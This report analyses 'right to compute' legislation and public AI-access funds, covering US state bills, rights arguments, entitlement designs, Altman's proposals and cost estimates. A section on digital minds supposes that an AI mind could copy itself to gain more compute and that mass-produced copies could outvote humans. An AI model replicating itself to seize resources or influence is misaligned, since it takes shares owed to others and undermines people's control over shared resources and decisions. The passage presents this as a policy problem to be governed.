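New Hampshire considered a right to compute twice. Representative Keith Ammon proposed a state constitutional amendment, which the House rejected by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. An ordinary bill reached a Senate vote on 14 May but ended up in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). In Ohio, a House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, but it still needed to pass both chambers, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact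 the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. Gizmodo also mentions a bill in South Dakota and one in Idaho that failed in committee. The Idaho bill would have prohibited regulation aimed specifically at AI, without creating a right.

Supporters often say that a computer amplifies thought as a printing press amplifies speech. Their more immediate worry is AI regulation. Ammon got the idea from Steve Cobb, an employee of an AI start-up who was alarmed by a Californian AI safety bill, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying arm, counts more than 2,000 state bills on AI and related technologies, and more than 100 that became law in 2025 alone.

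Critics fear that large companies will benefit most, because the laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. Supporters reply, in State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained*, that governments can keep focused safety rules and only have to justify broad ones. Both may be right. The laws give a student with a laptop the same protection as a company with a data centre, but the rules that governments want to make mostly concern data centres and commercial AI, so the companies that run them gain most from the stricter test.

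A right in an ordinary statute is also much weaker than freedom of speech, because a later legislature can repeal it, or pass a new restriction and declare that the restriction meets the test. So in practice the statute mainly restrains state agencies and local governments. The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* page describes the bill's purpose as limiting further regulation of certain computational systems, and the bill as introduced applied to agencies and local governments but not to the legislature. New Hampshire lawmakers voted down a constitutional amendment that would have bound the legislature too.

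### Why nobody has to supply anything

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act does not require anyone to provide computers to people who cannot afford them. If an AI company closes a customer's account, the customer cannot rely on the Act, because the company is not part of the government.

The Center for Data Innovation argues that heavy regulation would widen the gap between people with advanced AI and people without it, partly by raising costs. This is plausible for some rules, but even if lighter regulation kept prices lower, people who could not pay those prices would still be excluded.

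A strong liberty right could obstruct an access fund. Suppose Montana required every large data centre to set aside 2% of its capacity for public use. The rule would restrict what owners do with their machines, so the state would have to show that it was necessary. The owners could argue that buying the same capacity with tax revenue would restrict them less. In a state that protects this right, a fund should therefore plan to buy its compute.

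### The argument for a claim right

A claim right needs an argument of its own. The usual one has four premises:

1. People have rights to education, work, information and political participation.
2. AI is becoming necessary for exercising those rights.
3. Whatever is necessary for exercising a right is itself owed.
4. Somebody can provide AI at reasonable cost.

Manila Bulletin's column *Make access to AI a human right* (2025) makes most of the case for a right to compute. It argues that existing rights "presume practical means to exercise them" and that AI increasingly provides those means. The column proposes a minimum level of affordable, reliable and private access for everyone, with public provision through libraries, schools and clinics, but explicitly rejects unlimited use.

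#### The rights people already have

Few people would dispute the first premise, but these rights differ in strength. The main treaty on the subject, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, requires free primary education for all. It also recognizes a right to the opportunity to earn a living by freely chosen work, which is weaker than a right to a job. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so an American arguing from a right to education would have to rely on a state constitution. Freedom of information is mostly a liberty right, so governments may not censor newspapers but do not have to provide them.

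#### Whether AI is necessary

Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that AI is becoming a condition of equal opportunity. They expect people without AI tools for learning, job matching, health information and public services to fall further and further behind. They also think access to AI will make merit count for less, because someone who pays for a premium model can outperform a person who spent years acquiring the skill. They do not measure how much people without AI have lost so far.

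The word "necessary" covers several situations. One of the Manila Bulletin's examples is a student who can learn chemistry from an AI tutor in a district with no chemistry teacher. The student needs the tutor because the district has not hired a teacher. If the student has a right to learn chemistry, the district must provide either a teacher or a tutor that works about as well, and a district with a good teacher does nothing wrong by withholding the AI tutor.

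Competition creates a different kind of need. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants for a job use AI to improve their applications. The other ten may lose out with applications that would have succeeded five years earlier, so they need AI only because the other applicants have it. Free access would remove their disadvantage, but the employer could also remove it by testing all 100 applicants in person without AI.

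The need for AI access is clearest when a government creates it. If a welfare office accepts claims only through an AI assistant, a claimant without access to one loses money they are legally entitled to. A Manila Bulletin column adds that when institutions use AI to judge people, those people need AI of their own to check and contest the decisions. But it also calls for everyone to have a right to opt out and reach a human being in matters such as health, finance and justice. The claim to AI weakens as that alternative improves, because people need AI less.

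AI is therefore necessary for some people in some situations, but not yet for everyone. This may change quickly, because a school system or an employer can come to depend on a new tool within a few years.

#### Whether the means to a right is owed

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, rejected the third premise in a 2012 *New York Times* essay, *Internet Access Is Not a Human Right*. He argued that technology enables people to exercise rights but is not itself a right. People without a horse once found it hard to make a living, but the right that mattered was the right to make a living, and a charter that had guaranteed everyone a horse would look absurd today.

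The philosopher Merten Reglitz takes the opposite view in *The Human Right to Free Internet Access* (2020). Reglitz argues that so much political debate has moved online that people without the internet no longer have a fair chance to speak, organise or hold officials to account. Reglitz concludes that governments should leave access uncensored and pay for it when people can't afford it.

Reglitz can defend a right to internet access even if people value the internet only as a means to other things. Most defendants cannot get a fair trial without a lawyer, so many countries provide lawyers free of charge. The same reasoning applies to Cerf's example of a horse. In a place where nobody could earn a living without a horse, a government that owed people a livelihood would have owed them horses until something replaced them. The disagreement is partly about where to write the right down. A constitution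 or treaty should name the lasting purpose, such as education, while an ordinary statute can name the technology, because a legislature can amend the statute when the technology changes.

The example of the lawyer also shows where the premise fails. A state owes defendants a lawyer because it owes them a fair trial, but it does not owe publishers a printing press, because freedom of the press only forbids interference. So the premise holds for education, which states must supply, and for the parts of political life they must organise, such as elections. Applying it to free speech requires adding, as Reglitz does, that a freedom is not worth enough to people who have no effective way to use it.

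Reglitz's argument is also weaker for AI than for the internet. People who are offline cannot join an online debate, but people without an AI model can still read and answer posts that others wrote with one. In education the argument may be stronger for AI, because a good AI tutor can help a pupil who has no teacher more than an internet connection alone can.

#### The right to share in scientific progress

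Supporters of public AI can avoid Cerf's objection by relying on Article 15(1)(b) of the same covenant. It gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications, so they need not prove that AI is necessary for some other right. Lamchek (2025), in *Human rights and taxation in the digital economy*, finds three interests in this right: protection from harmful uses of science, a share in its benefits, and participation in scientific work. States have to pursue all three, even where the interests compete. The share in benefits supports an access fund, and the protection from harm supports an alignment fee, so a government could cite the same article for both.

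Lamchek uses the right to science to argue about taxation. Other writers had proposed that companies pay a kind of rent on the data they collect from the public. Lamchek would extend the rent to algorithms and computing power, because these rest on the work of generations of scientists and on public investment. Apple could not have made the iPhone without the internet, the microchip and the touch screen, all of which received substantial public money. This is a good reason to charge technology companies, but it does not show that people should receive their share in the form of AI. The uses Lamchek considers for the revenue include a basic income and neglected medical research.

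Crowcroft and colleagues come closer to a right of access. They think it is wrong to sell AI only to people who can afford it, because developers train models largely on texts, images and research that the public produced. They compare AI with public libraries and point out that patents and copyrights expire, after which anyone can use the work. But the comparison with patents supports a narrower rule than they want, under which a company would have its model to itself for some years and then have to release it. That period would have to be very short, because a patent typically lasts 20 years and a 20-year-old AI model would be obsolete.

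Article 2(1) of the covenant requires each state to realise the rights progressively, as far as its available resources allow, so nobody could use it to demand a fixed number of tokens immediately. The article also mentions international assistance and cooperation. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) concludes from this that closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries is a legal duty, not charity. Its proposals include open-weight models and phased access to compute for poorer countries.

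#### Whether the cost is reasonable

A rich country can probably afford to give every pupil an AI subscription. American public schools spend about $17,000 a year per pupil, and a subscription at $20 a month would add $240, or 1.4%. In a country that can spend only $60 a year on each pupil, the same subscription would cost four times that amount. Lamchek reports the lawyer and economist Philip Harvey's objection to basic income, that a generous payment would use up money that other social rights require. A poor country that bought AI subscriptions before textbooks would have the same problem.

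Crowcroft and colleagues worry more about energy. They imagine AI spreading through ordinary phone apps until 1.47 billion people use it, each sending 60 requests a second at peak times, for a total of 88 billion requests a second. That total depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of 60 requests a second. If each person sent 100 requests a day, spread evenly, the total would be about 1.7 million a second, roughly 50,000 times smaller. Falling costs per task also help, although people tend to use more of something as it gets cheaper.

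Their solution is still useful if energy turns out to be less scarce than they fear. They call access an "intergenerational" right because people alive now must not use so much energy that they harm later generations. Simple steps would run on phones or in small local data centres, and large data centres would handle only the difficult ones. When capacity ran short, the system would divide it by a fairness rule. One of the rules they suggest, max-min fairness, raises each person's allocation at the same rate until that person has enough or capacity runs out. If three people want 2, 4 and 10 units and only 12 are available, they get 2, 4 and 6. If a power shortage then cuts the supply to 9, they get 2, 3.5 and 3.5, so most of the cut falls on the person who wanted 10.

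Under such a rule, people have a right to a fair share rather than a fixed amount. A fund can always meet this duty by shrinking the shares, but a very small share may be useless. A student who needs 2 units of compute to finish an assignment gains nothing from 0.1. A fund therefore also needs a minimum amount, whose size is a separate decision.

The four premises do not establish a general human right to AI today, mainly because most people do not yet need AI. They do establish that when a government already owes someone a service, and AI is the only practical way to deliver it or apply for it, the government owes that person a model that works. A legislature can offer much more, as many do with libraries, without first proving that anyone has a right to it.

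### Compute, a working model or a result

A fund could send eight powerful chips to a rural school, giving it more computing capacity than most schools in the world, without helping any pupil. The school might have no engineer, lose electricity most afternoons, and have no available model that handles the pupils' language well. According to Effoduh and colleagues, about 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022, and the continent has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. Crowcroft and colleagues add that current systems serve speakers of English and other widely used languages best. Giving everyone the same number of tokens would therefore help some people more than others.

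Effoduh and colleagues draw on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which is based on the observation that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. An equal distribution of resources can therefore leave people with very unequal opportunities. This is a strong argument against defining the right as a quantity of compute.

Another option is to guarantee the result. Cerf preferred to describe human rights by the outcomes societies want to secure, and a right to an education lets a government choose whether to provide it through teachers, books or AI. But an access fund cannot guarantee that a pupil will pass chemistry, because the pupil may never open even an excellent tutoring program.

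For most people, a right to compute would most sensibly be a right to a working model that they can reach with the equipment they have, that works in a language they speak, and that performs certain tasks to a stated standard. A court could judge whether a fund had supplied that. Researchers, however, may need raw compute to test or rebuild a model. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that even they have no general entitlement to unlimited compute. The important question is whether universities and public-interest researchers have enough to check companies' claims without depending on those companies.

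*The Right to AI* (2025), by Rashid Mushkani and colleagues, uses a similar phrase to mean that the people whose lives AI affects should take part in developing and governing it. The paper models this right on the "right to the city", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that residents should shape the places where they live. Taking part is separate from having access, since someone could have unlimited free use of a model but no say in how it behaves, or sit on a citizens' panel that set a model's rules but be unable to afford it. An access fund would satisfy this right only if its users had some influence over which models it offered and on what terms. Lamchek's interest in participation would also support giving them that influence.

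### Losing access through misuse

The holder of the workshop's licence to ride in an autonomous vehicle could lose it after a suspension, which raises the question of whether someone can forfeit a right to AI. The question is fairly simple under Montana's liberty right, because the Act covers only lawful purposes, so the state can punish a person who uses a model to commit fraud. Taking away all of the person's computers would be harder to justify, because a narrower penalty would usually be enough.

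The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about the internet in 2017, in *Packingham v. North Carolina*. North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites that children could join. The court struck the law down because it cut people off from too much lawful speech, although it said a state could prohibit specific conduct, such as contacting a minor.

A claim right that derives from other rights should work in much the same way. Prisoners do not lose their right to education, so a person who used a public model to write scams should not lose the AI tutor that serves as their teacher. The fund could restrict that person to tutoring and official forms, monitor their use more closely, and set a date for the restriction to end. If the right to AI came instead from a right to share in the benefits of science, a temporary suspension would be easier to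 defend, because the person would lose a benefit but keep the means to other rights.

Some limits apply to everyone and do not depend on forfeiture. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that unrestricted AI help could be unacceptably risky where safety depends on keeping certain knowledge scarce, as with biological weapons. A fund can refuse such help to all its users without taking anything away from any one of them, just as a library does not have to stock every book.

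Companies already suspend users, who usually have little recourse. Marciniak thinks the danger to human rights is greatest when four conditions coincide: the service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would not necessarily help, because it binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law, but does not give people a direct claim against every private decision. All four conditions could easily hold if a fund bought access from a single company. The fund's contract should therefore guarantee suspended users an explanation and an appeal to someone outside the company, and the fund should have a second supplier for people who win their appeals.

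### When AI systems are members of society

In all these arguments, AI is something that people use. If some AI systems had minds of their own, they might have a different kind of claim to compute. People use compute for tasks such as studying or applying for jobs, but a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on a computer, would need it to exist. Cerf's objection to guaranteeing mere tools, such as a horse, would not apply, because such a mind would need compute as people need food.

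Nobody knows whether present AI systems have experiences, and Bostrom and Shulman say the answer is not obvious. They very tentatively propose two principles, under which beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came into existence. A fund that accepted both principles could not reject a digital mind simply because it ran on silicon or was a copy.

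One proposed charter of minds' rights would guarantee each mind a minimum number of operations per second, perhaps one trillion, to protect it from being switched off or slowed almost to a standstill. This seems cheap at first. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could supply 1,000 such minimums, so if it rents for $2.50 an hour, each minimum costs about $22 a year.

A guaranteed minimum of a trillion operations a second may be very little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to perform the tasks that a human brain does. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. On those two assumptions, a mind that needed as much computation as a human brain would experience less than nine hours a year on the minimum. Other minds might need far less computation, so giving every mind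 the same number of operations would treat them very unequally.

#### Why a guarantee for each mind fails

Copying causes a worse problem. If a mind and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days, and their minimums would cost about $23 billion a year. Human populations cannot grow nearly as fast, so welfare states can promise something to every child without first limiting births. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that with digital minds, any universal safety net, such as a basic income, would need rules on reproduction even in the short run.

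Guaranteeing each mind a fixed amount of compute would exhaust the budget as minds copy themselves. Dividing a fixed supply equally avoids this, but copying then shrinks the share each mind is guaranteed. Suppose 1,000 minds each receive 0.1% of the available compute, and one of them makes 999 copies of itself. The original and its copies now receive just over 50% in total, and every other mind's share falls to 0.05%. Any mind that wants more compute, or any company that owns minds, therefore has a reason to make copies.

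Copying would also affect the fund's politics. Whoever could mass-produce minds that reliably supported a cause could outvote everyone else, and might vote for a larger allowance. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to regulate the creation of such minds or give up "one person, one vote" in its present form.

#### Limits that could make it work

The most direct limit is to require permission to create a mind. Bostrom and Shulman want to regulate AI reproduction partly for the sake of the new minds, since a company or state that creates them for its own purposes may not care whether they have good lives. A legislature could also make creators pay for the minimum in advance. At a 3% annual return, a deposit of about $730 per mind would yield $22 a year indefinitely. Deposits would protect the fund's budget, but a rich company could still deposit $730 million for a million copies, so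 the voting problem would remain.

Another approach is to give each family of copies one allowance. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. A family of 1,000 copies would have to choose between running one member at full speed and running all of them at a thousandth of that speed, and copying would not gain anyone more compute. The rule becomes harsh once the copies have led different lives for years. They are then separate individuals, much like human siblings, and the fund would need a rule for when a copy becomes entitled to its own allowance.

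The principle about origins allows some differences in treatment. Bostrom and Shulman think a law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if the copies had full moral status, to discourage people from making them. Denying the copies compute would be much more severe, since it could end their existence. Storing them might be a tolerable compromise. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving the states of early AI systems so that the systems can receive benefits later, and a fund could likewise store illegal copies cheaply until it had the capacity to run them.

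Humans would also need protection from dilution, which a fixed share of the total would provide no matter how many copies anyone made. Bostrom and Shulman think there is a plausible case for giving every person access to a fantastically good life. They see weaker but still plausible cases for giving each person at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction of all wealth, such as 10%. They reason that a future economy could be so large that even 0.01% of it would satisfy most human wishes, while digital minds could use the other 99.99%. A compute fund could likewise reserve a tenth of its capacity for humans and apply the copying rules to the rest.

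None of these limits would work if people could secretly make copies on their own machines. Bostrom and Shulman therefore believe society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a digital mind, including privately owned computers. That conflicts with a right to compute like Montana's. Preventing the hidden abuse of conscious beings would surely be a compelling interest, but constant surveillance of every computer would hardly be a narrow way to pursue it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that could look at everything on a machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then erase its memory of the inspection.

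## Deciding what a universal-access fund guarantees each person

A law that creates an access fund has to specify what each eligible person gets. The benefit could be hours on AI chips, tokens or credits to spend on AI services, free use of a named model, cash, or shares in AI companies. Two benefits that cost the same when the law passes may be worth very different amounts two years later, because AI prices fall quickly.

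| Entitlement | What a person can do with it | Effect of falling AI prices | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip hours | Run or train any model, with the right skills | Each hour buys less valuable computation | Most people cannot use them |
| Tokens | Use AI up to a fixed quantity | The allowance loses cash value | A quantity does not guarantee quality |
| Credits in dollars | Buy from any participating company | The allowance buys more AI | People who don't want AI gain nothing |
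| A named model | Use one service freely | The fund pays less, but the model falls behind | Users depend on one vendor |
| Cash | Buy anything | The money buys more AI | People may not spend it on AI |
| Shares | Collect dividends, or sell | Depends on company profits | Pays little until the fund is large |

Tokens seem like a better unit than chip hours for most people, but a million tokens from a small model can cost a hundredth as much as a million from a leading one. If the law guaranteed only a number of tokens, a fund could supply them all from the cheapest model on the market, so the law would also have to set a quality standard.

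### Sam Altman's changing proposals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has probably done more than anyone to popularise the idea of giving people compute, though he keeps changing the form it would take. He had long supported universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. In May 2024 he told the *All-In* podcast that the future might look more like "universal basic compute". According to TechSpot, everybody would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a model that did not yet exist, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Altman did not say how big the share would be or who would pay for it.

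Altman was more hesitant in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). He mentions a "compute budget" to let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but says such ideas sound strange and that making AI as cheap as possible might be enough. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Altman says the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a budget that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years, and guaranteeing it would hardly matter unless people wanted better models or used them far more.

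The only version with numbers dates from July 2025. In This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), an episode of the comedian Theo Von's podcast, Altman imagined a world that generates 20 quintillion tokens a year. The market would get 12 quintillion as usual, and 8 billion people would share the other 8 quintillion equally. They could sell their tokens, or pool them for something like an art project. Altman said that each person would get 1 trillion tokens, but the correct figure is a thousand times smaller:

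8 × 10¹⁸ tokens / 8 × 10⁹ people = 10⁹ tokens, or 1 billion each

Giving each person a trillion tokens a year would take 400 times the world's entire output in his example. OpenAI's heaviest internal user gets through about 100 billion tokens a month, or 1.2 trillion a year, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), so a trillion each would let everyone use nearly as much AI as that person. A billion tokens would last that user about seven hours, but spread over a year it is still 2.7 million tokens a day, far more than anyone could read.

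Even the smaller share, a billion tokens a year, would cost $2,000 per person at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. Giving it to 8 billion people would cost $16 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the world's economic output. Altman called it a "crazy idea" and made up the quantities on the spot, so they shouldn't be taken as a plan. The structure is more interesting than the quantities because a fixed fraction of the world's AI capacity would grow with the industry, unlike a fixed number of tokens. Altman said he wanted people to have a stake in the future and some say in it, and doubted that a monthly cheque would give them either.

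By 2026 Altman had moved further from cash. In a 30 April interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, he said that his belief in basic income had weakened, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes his alternative, in which compute had become one option among several: "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

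OpenAI had published a policy paper earlier that month, and had received more than 400 responses to it by June, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It also proposes a "Right to AI", but according to the extracts in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, taking part in the AI economy should require only useful, affordable and private models, not the most powerful ones. This amounts to a modest guarantee of access plus a share of the profits. OpenAI has since adopted the more ambitious aim of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", though a company's aim doesn't entitle anyone to one.

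### Whether credits make people depend on a vendor

Weeks objects that these schemes would run through infrastructure that the technology companies own. Voters who dislike a public benefit can elect someone to change it, but someone who dislikes a company's terms can only complain or leave, which Weeks calls "the difference between being a citizen and being a customer". People also can't pay the rent with compute, whereas they can spend cash on rent or groceries, or donate it to a campaign against the people whose taxes paid for it.

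Critics also doubt OpenAI's sincerity. Tech Policy Press notes that the company lobbied California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047, a safety bill that would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. Newsom vetoed the bill. The article allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state regulating AI. Even so, the veto denied Californians a form of public access that would not have depended on any AI company's goodwill.

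Weeks compares public cash with private credits, which confuses the form of the benefit with who provides it. A legislature could fund credits through taxation, let people spend them with any company that met its standards, and answer to voters for the result. Private cash can also come with conditions. Worldcoin, another of Altman's projects, gave $50 in cryptocurrency to people who let it scan their irises. According to TechSpot, Spain, France and Portugal were among the countries that temporarily banned it over privacy.

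The complaint is much stronger against credits that work with only one company. Like a shop's gift cards, these credits cost the issuer less than their face value and bring in customers who might have gone elsewhere. Switching also gets harder as a model accumulates a person's documents, preferences and past conversations. A fund could reduce the problem by making credits valid with several vendors and requiring each vendor to let users take their data with them, but people still couldn't spend the credits on other needs, such as food.

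### Cash or shares instead

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways to share the wealth from AI that could do most human work. They rank them by how much control each gives people over the capital, meaning the companies and machines that produce the income:

- *Universal basic income* gives people cash, and they influence companies only as voters.
- *A sovereign wealth fund* makes the state a shareholder on their behalf.
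- *Universal basic capital* gives people their own shares, with dividends and perhaps votes.
- *Capital with kill switches* would also let people shut down particular machines, as workers can stop work by striking.

Trammell and Ho don't place compute credits on this scale. Credits are a public service if people can't sell them and close to a basic income if they can. Neither kind lets holders vote on what an AI company does, so Altman's token shares would provide little of the influence he intended.

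The advantage of giving cash is that people usually know what they need. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to provide something directly: people may choose badly, their choices may affect others, or the state may get it more cheaply. They are discussing ownership of capital, but the reasons also apply to AI access. Someone who has never used a good AI tutor may underestimate it, though a free month would correct that. A pupil who learns more will probably benefit other people a little. The best reason is price, because if a government buying for millions of people could get a $20 subscription for $8, everyone who valued it at more than $8 would be better off with the subscription than with the $8.

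Altman's own cash experiment is only slightly relevant. OpenResearch, a non-profit he helped fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. According to The Asia Business Daily, most of the extra spending went on food, housing, transport and other basics. People with those needs would have got little out of compute credits. But ChatGPT came out two-thirds of the way through the trial, so the trial can't show how much AI people would buy with cash today.

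Supporters of universal basic capital think that cash payments don't address the main problem, which is concentrated ownership. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, note that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares, and argue that if AI replaces workers, these owners will receive a growing share of income. They also say it is unclear how anyone would divide up universal basic compute in practice. Trammell and Ho add the argument that a government may stop paying people whose work it no longer needs, but would find it harder to take away their shares. They also give the counter-argument that rich countries already support millions of pensioners and disabled people whose labour employers hardly value.

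The difficulty with shares is that a fund would need so many of them. If a fund pays out 3% of its value a year, it needs $8,000 per person to cover a $20-a-month subscription. For 267 million American adults, that comes to $2.1 trillion, slightly more than Norway's oil fund, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. Altman once suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares. If the taxed companies were worth $5 trillion in total, the fund would receive $125 billion of shares a year and take 17 years to reach $2.1 trillion, ignoring any growth in the shares' value. New American savings accounts for children start with $1,000 of public money, which at 3% would yield $30 a year, enough for six weeks of a subscription.

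#### Senator Sanders's fund

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a faster method, in which a national fund would take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government would have voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, and could use them to block harmful decisions. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share these goals but expect the plan to backfire. They argue that a government whose fund grew with AI companies' share prices would want to relax regulation, limit competition and encourage people to use AI even where it was inappropriate. In their view, the large stakes that Norway's fund owns in oil companies have made the Norwegian government less willing to act on climate change, without making it more able to steer the companies.

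The Norwegian example is open to dispute, since Norway would depend on oil even if its fund held no oil shares. But an access fund that owned half of an AI company and also bought subscriptions from it would have a direct conflict of interest, because a price rise would benefit it as a shareholder and hurt it as a customer. A fund with shares across the whole economy, which OpenAI's paper would allow, would have less reason to protect AI companies in particular.

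Sanders and Schneier would raise money through a tax on data-centre energy or tokens, and would influence AI separately, through a "public option", a model that public institutions build and run. They point to Apertus, a Swiss public model that is far more transparent than the leading commercial models but can't match their performance. Such a model would suit a fund that guaranteed each person AI for basic tasks, and nobody could withdraw it for commercial reasons.

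### Whether people may sell their credits

Altman's 2024 and 2025 versions both let people sell their compute. Suppose each adult gets a $20 credit every month. Someone who already spends $20 on AI can use the credit and keep the $20, so the right to resell makes no difference to them. Someone who doesn't want AI will try to sell. The likely buyers are businesses, which can already buy from the AI companies at list price and will buy from strangers only at a discount. If the discount is 30%, the seller gets $14 from a credit that cost the government $20, so the government would have done better to send cash.

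If the credit is for a number of tokens, its value also moves with the market. A person who sells 10 million tokens a month at $1.40 per million gets $14 in March. If the AI company halves its prices in April, the same tokens sell for $7, so the seller couldn't rely on the income for rent. If chips became scarce and AI prices rose, a token allowance would gain value while a fixed cash payment would not. That is the best argument for making compute saleable, but it depends on scarcity, and prices have mostly been falling.

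Resale also encourages fraud, because people could claim extra allowances under false names and sell them. The fund would therefore need strict identity checks, which may be why universal compute and iris scanning appeal to the same people. A personal login that its owner can't legally sell is worth much less to a fraudster, although a few people would still lend theirs to relatives.

If resale is forbidden, many people will leave their credits unused. If the fund pays an AI company $20 a month for every adult and 40% never log in, it wastes about $26 billion a year in a country the size of the United States. The fund can avoid most of this waste by paying only for people who used the service that month. It could also let people assign their allowance to a school or a research project, which keeps the attractive part of Altman's idea without creating a market, but it would have to stop employers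 from demanding the allowance as a condition of a job.

### What access would cost

At $20 a month, the annual cost for every American adult is:

267 million people × $20 × 12 months = $64 billion

How the cost changes over time depends on the wording of the guarantee. If the law promises a fixed level of ability, such as a model that can tutor a pupil in chemistry, the cost should fall quickly. At the 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI estimated, it would be about $5 billion after one year. If the law promises the best model available, the cost might not fall at all. OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus when it launched the subscription in 2023, and Quartz (2026) gives the same price for American customers three years later. Companies have passed on much of the progress to subscribers as far better models rather than lower prices.

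| What the fund guarantees | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level of ability, with steady use | $64 billion | $4.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Today's level of ability, with use growing fivefold a year | $64 billion | $25 billion | $9.5 billion |
| The best model, at an unchanged price | $64 billion | $64 billion | $64 billion |
| A model as good as the best of a year earlier | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion |

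The second row allows for Altman's observation that lower prices lead to much more use. The fourth row is a compromise that legislators could write into a statute. The guarantee would improve every year, but the public would stay a year behind, at about a thirteenth of the price. Last year's best model is probably good enough for a pupil learning chemistry, but it is less satisfactory for a job applicant whose rivals have this year's. The lag could be shortened to six months for a higher price. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a six-month lag reduces the cost by a factor of about 3.6, to $18 billion.

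All these figures use a subscription price to estimate the cost of providing the service, but the two can be very different. Light users subsidize heavy ones, a company may lose money on subscribers to gain market share, and a government would expect a discount for buying in bulk. People who don't subscribe now would probably use AI less than those who do. But agents that work for hours on their own could cost far more than $20 a month. A fund should ask bidders for a price per active user and a limit on use before it promises anything.

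An AI levy could not cover the full cost. Raising $64 billion from the worldwide revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would require a rate of 54%, which no industry could bear. A year's lag would reduce the rate to about 4%.

### How many people would gain

More than a billion people already use AI, many of them without paying, so a universal fund would spend a lot of its money on people who already have access. Suppose that 15% of American adults pay for a subscription, 50% use free versions and 35% don't use AI. If the fund bought every adult a subscription, $9.6 billion a year would go to people who already pay for one. If a third of the non-users started using AI, the fund would add 31 million users at a cost of more than $2,000 each. These percentages are invented, but a designer could measure the real ones with a survey before the fund began.

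The United States had a similar problem with broadband. From the end of 2021 until 2024, the Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, and about 23 million households joined. In a survey that the Federal Communications Commission published in February 2024, 68% of respondents said they had previously had inconsistent service or none, so the share with none was lower. The other 32% mostly gained money to spend on other things. New users would probably make up a smaller share of the recipients of a universal AI subsidy, because it would include rich households and because AI companies already give away basic models, whereas no internet provider gave away a basic connection.

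A fund can still help people who use free versions by giving them a better model and higher limits. In *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, Donner compares these users with people who buy mobile data in small prepaid amounts and "dip and sip", always aware of their remaining balance. Donner expects many AI users to ration themselves in the same way. Donner pays for a subscription, uses AI for everything from research to choosing films, and thinks this use would shrink considerably without the subscription. The comparison is plausible, but Donner has no measurements of how much people ration AI.

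If Donner is right, a visible token balance would be a poor form of access, because a pupil who worries about running out may not ask the second question that clears up a misunderstanding. A flat subscription that slows down after very heavy use would work better. Donner also points out that two people using the same brand of AI may get different models, depending on how they pay, and may not know it. The fund's contract should require companies to tell users about any switch to a weaker model.

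Restricting the fund to poor people would increase the share of recipients who are new users, but some people who qualified would never get through the application. Asking people to sign up is a simpler way to limit waste. Workers whose employers already provide a good model often wouldn't bother, and the fund would pay nothing for those who didn't if its contract charged only for active users.

### What governments have given people so far

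Malta has come closest to offering a whole population a paid AI service. In May 2026 it launched AI għal Kulħadd, or AI for All. According to OpenAI, the program gives people a free year of ChatGPT Plus once they finish a short course from the University of Malta. Thian reports in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access* that they can choose Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot instead. Applicants need a government electronic identity, and Maltese citizens living abroad also qualify.

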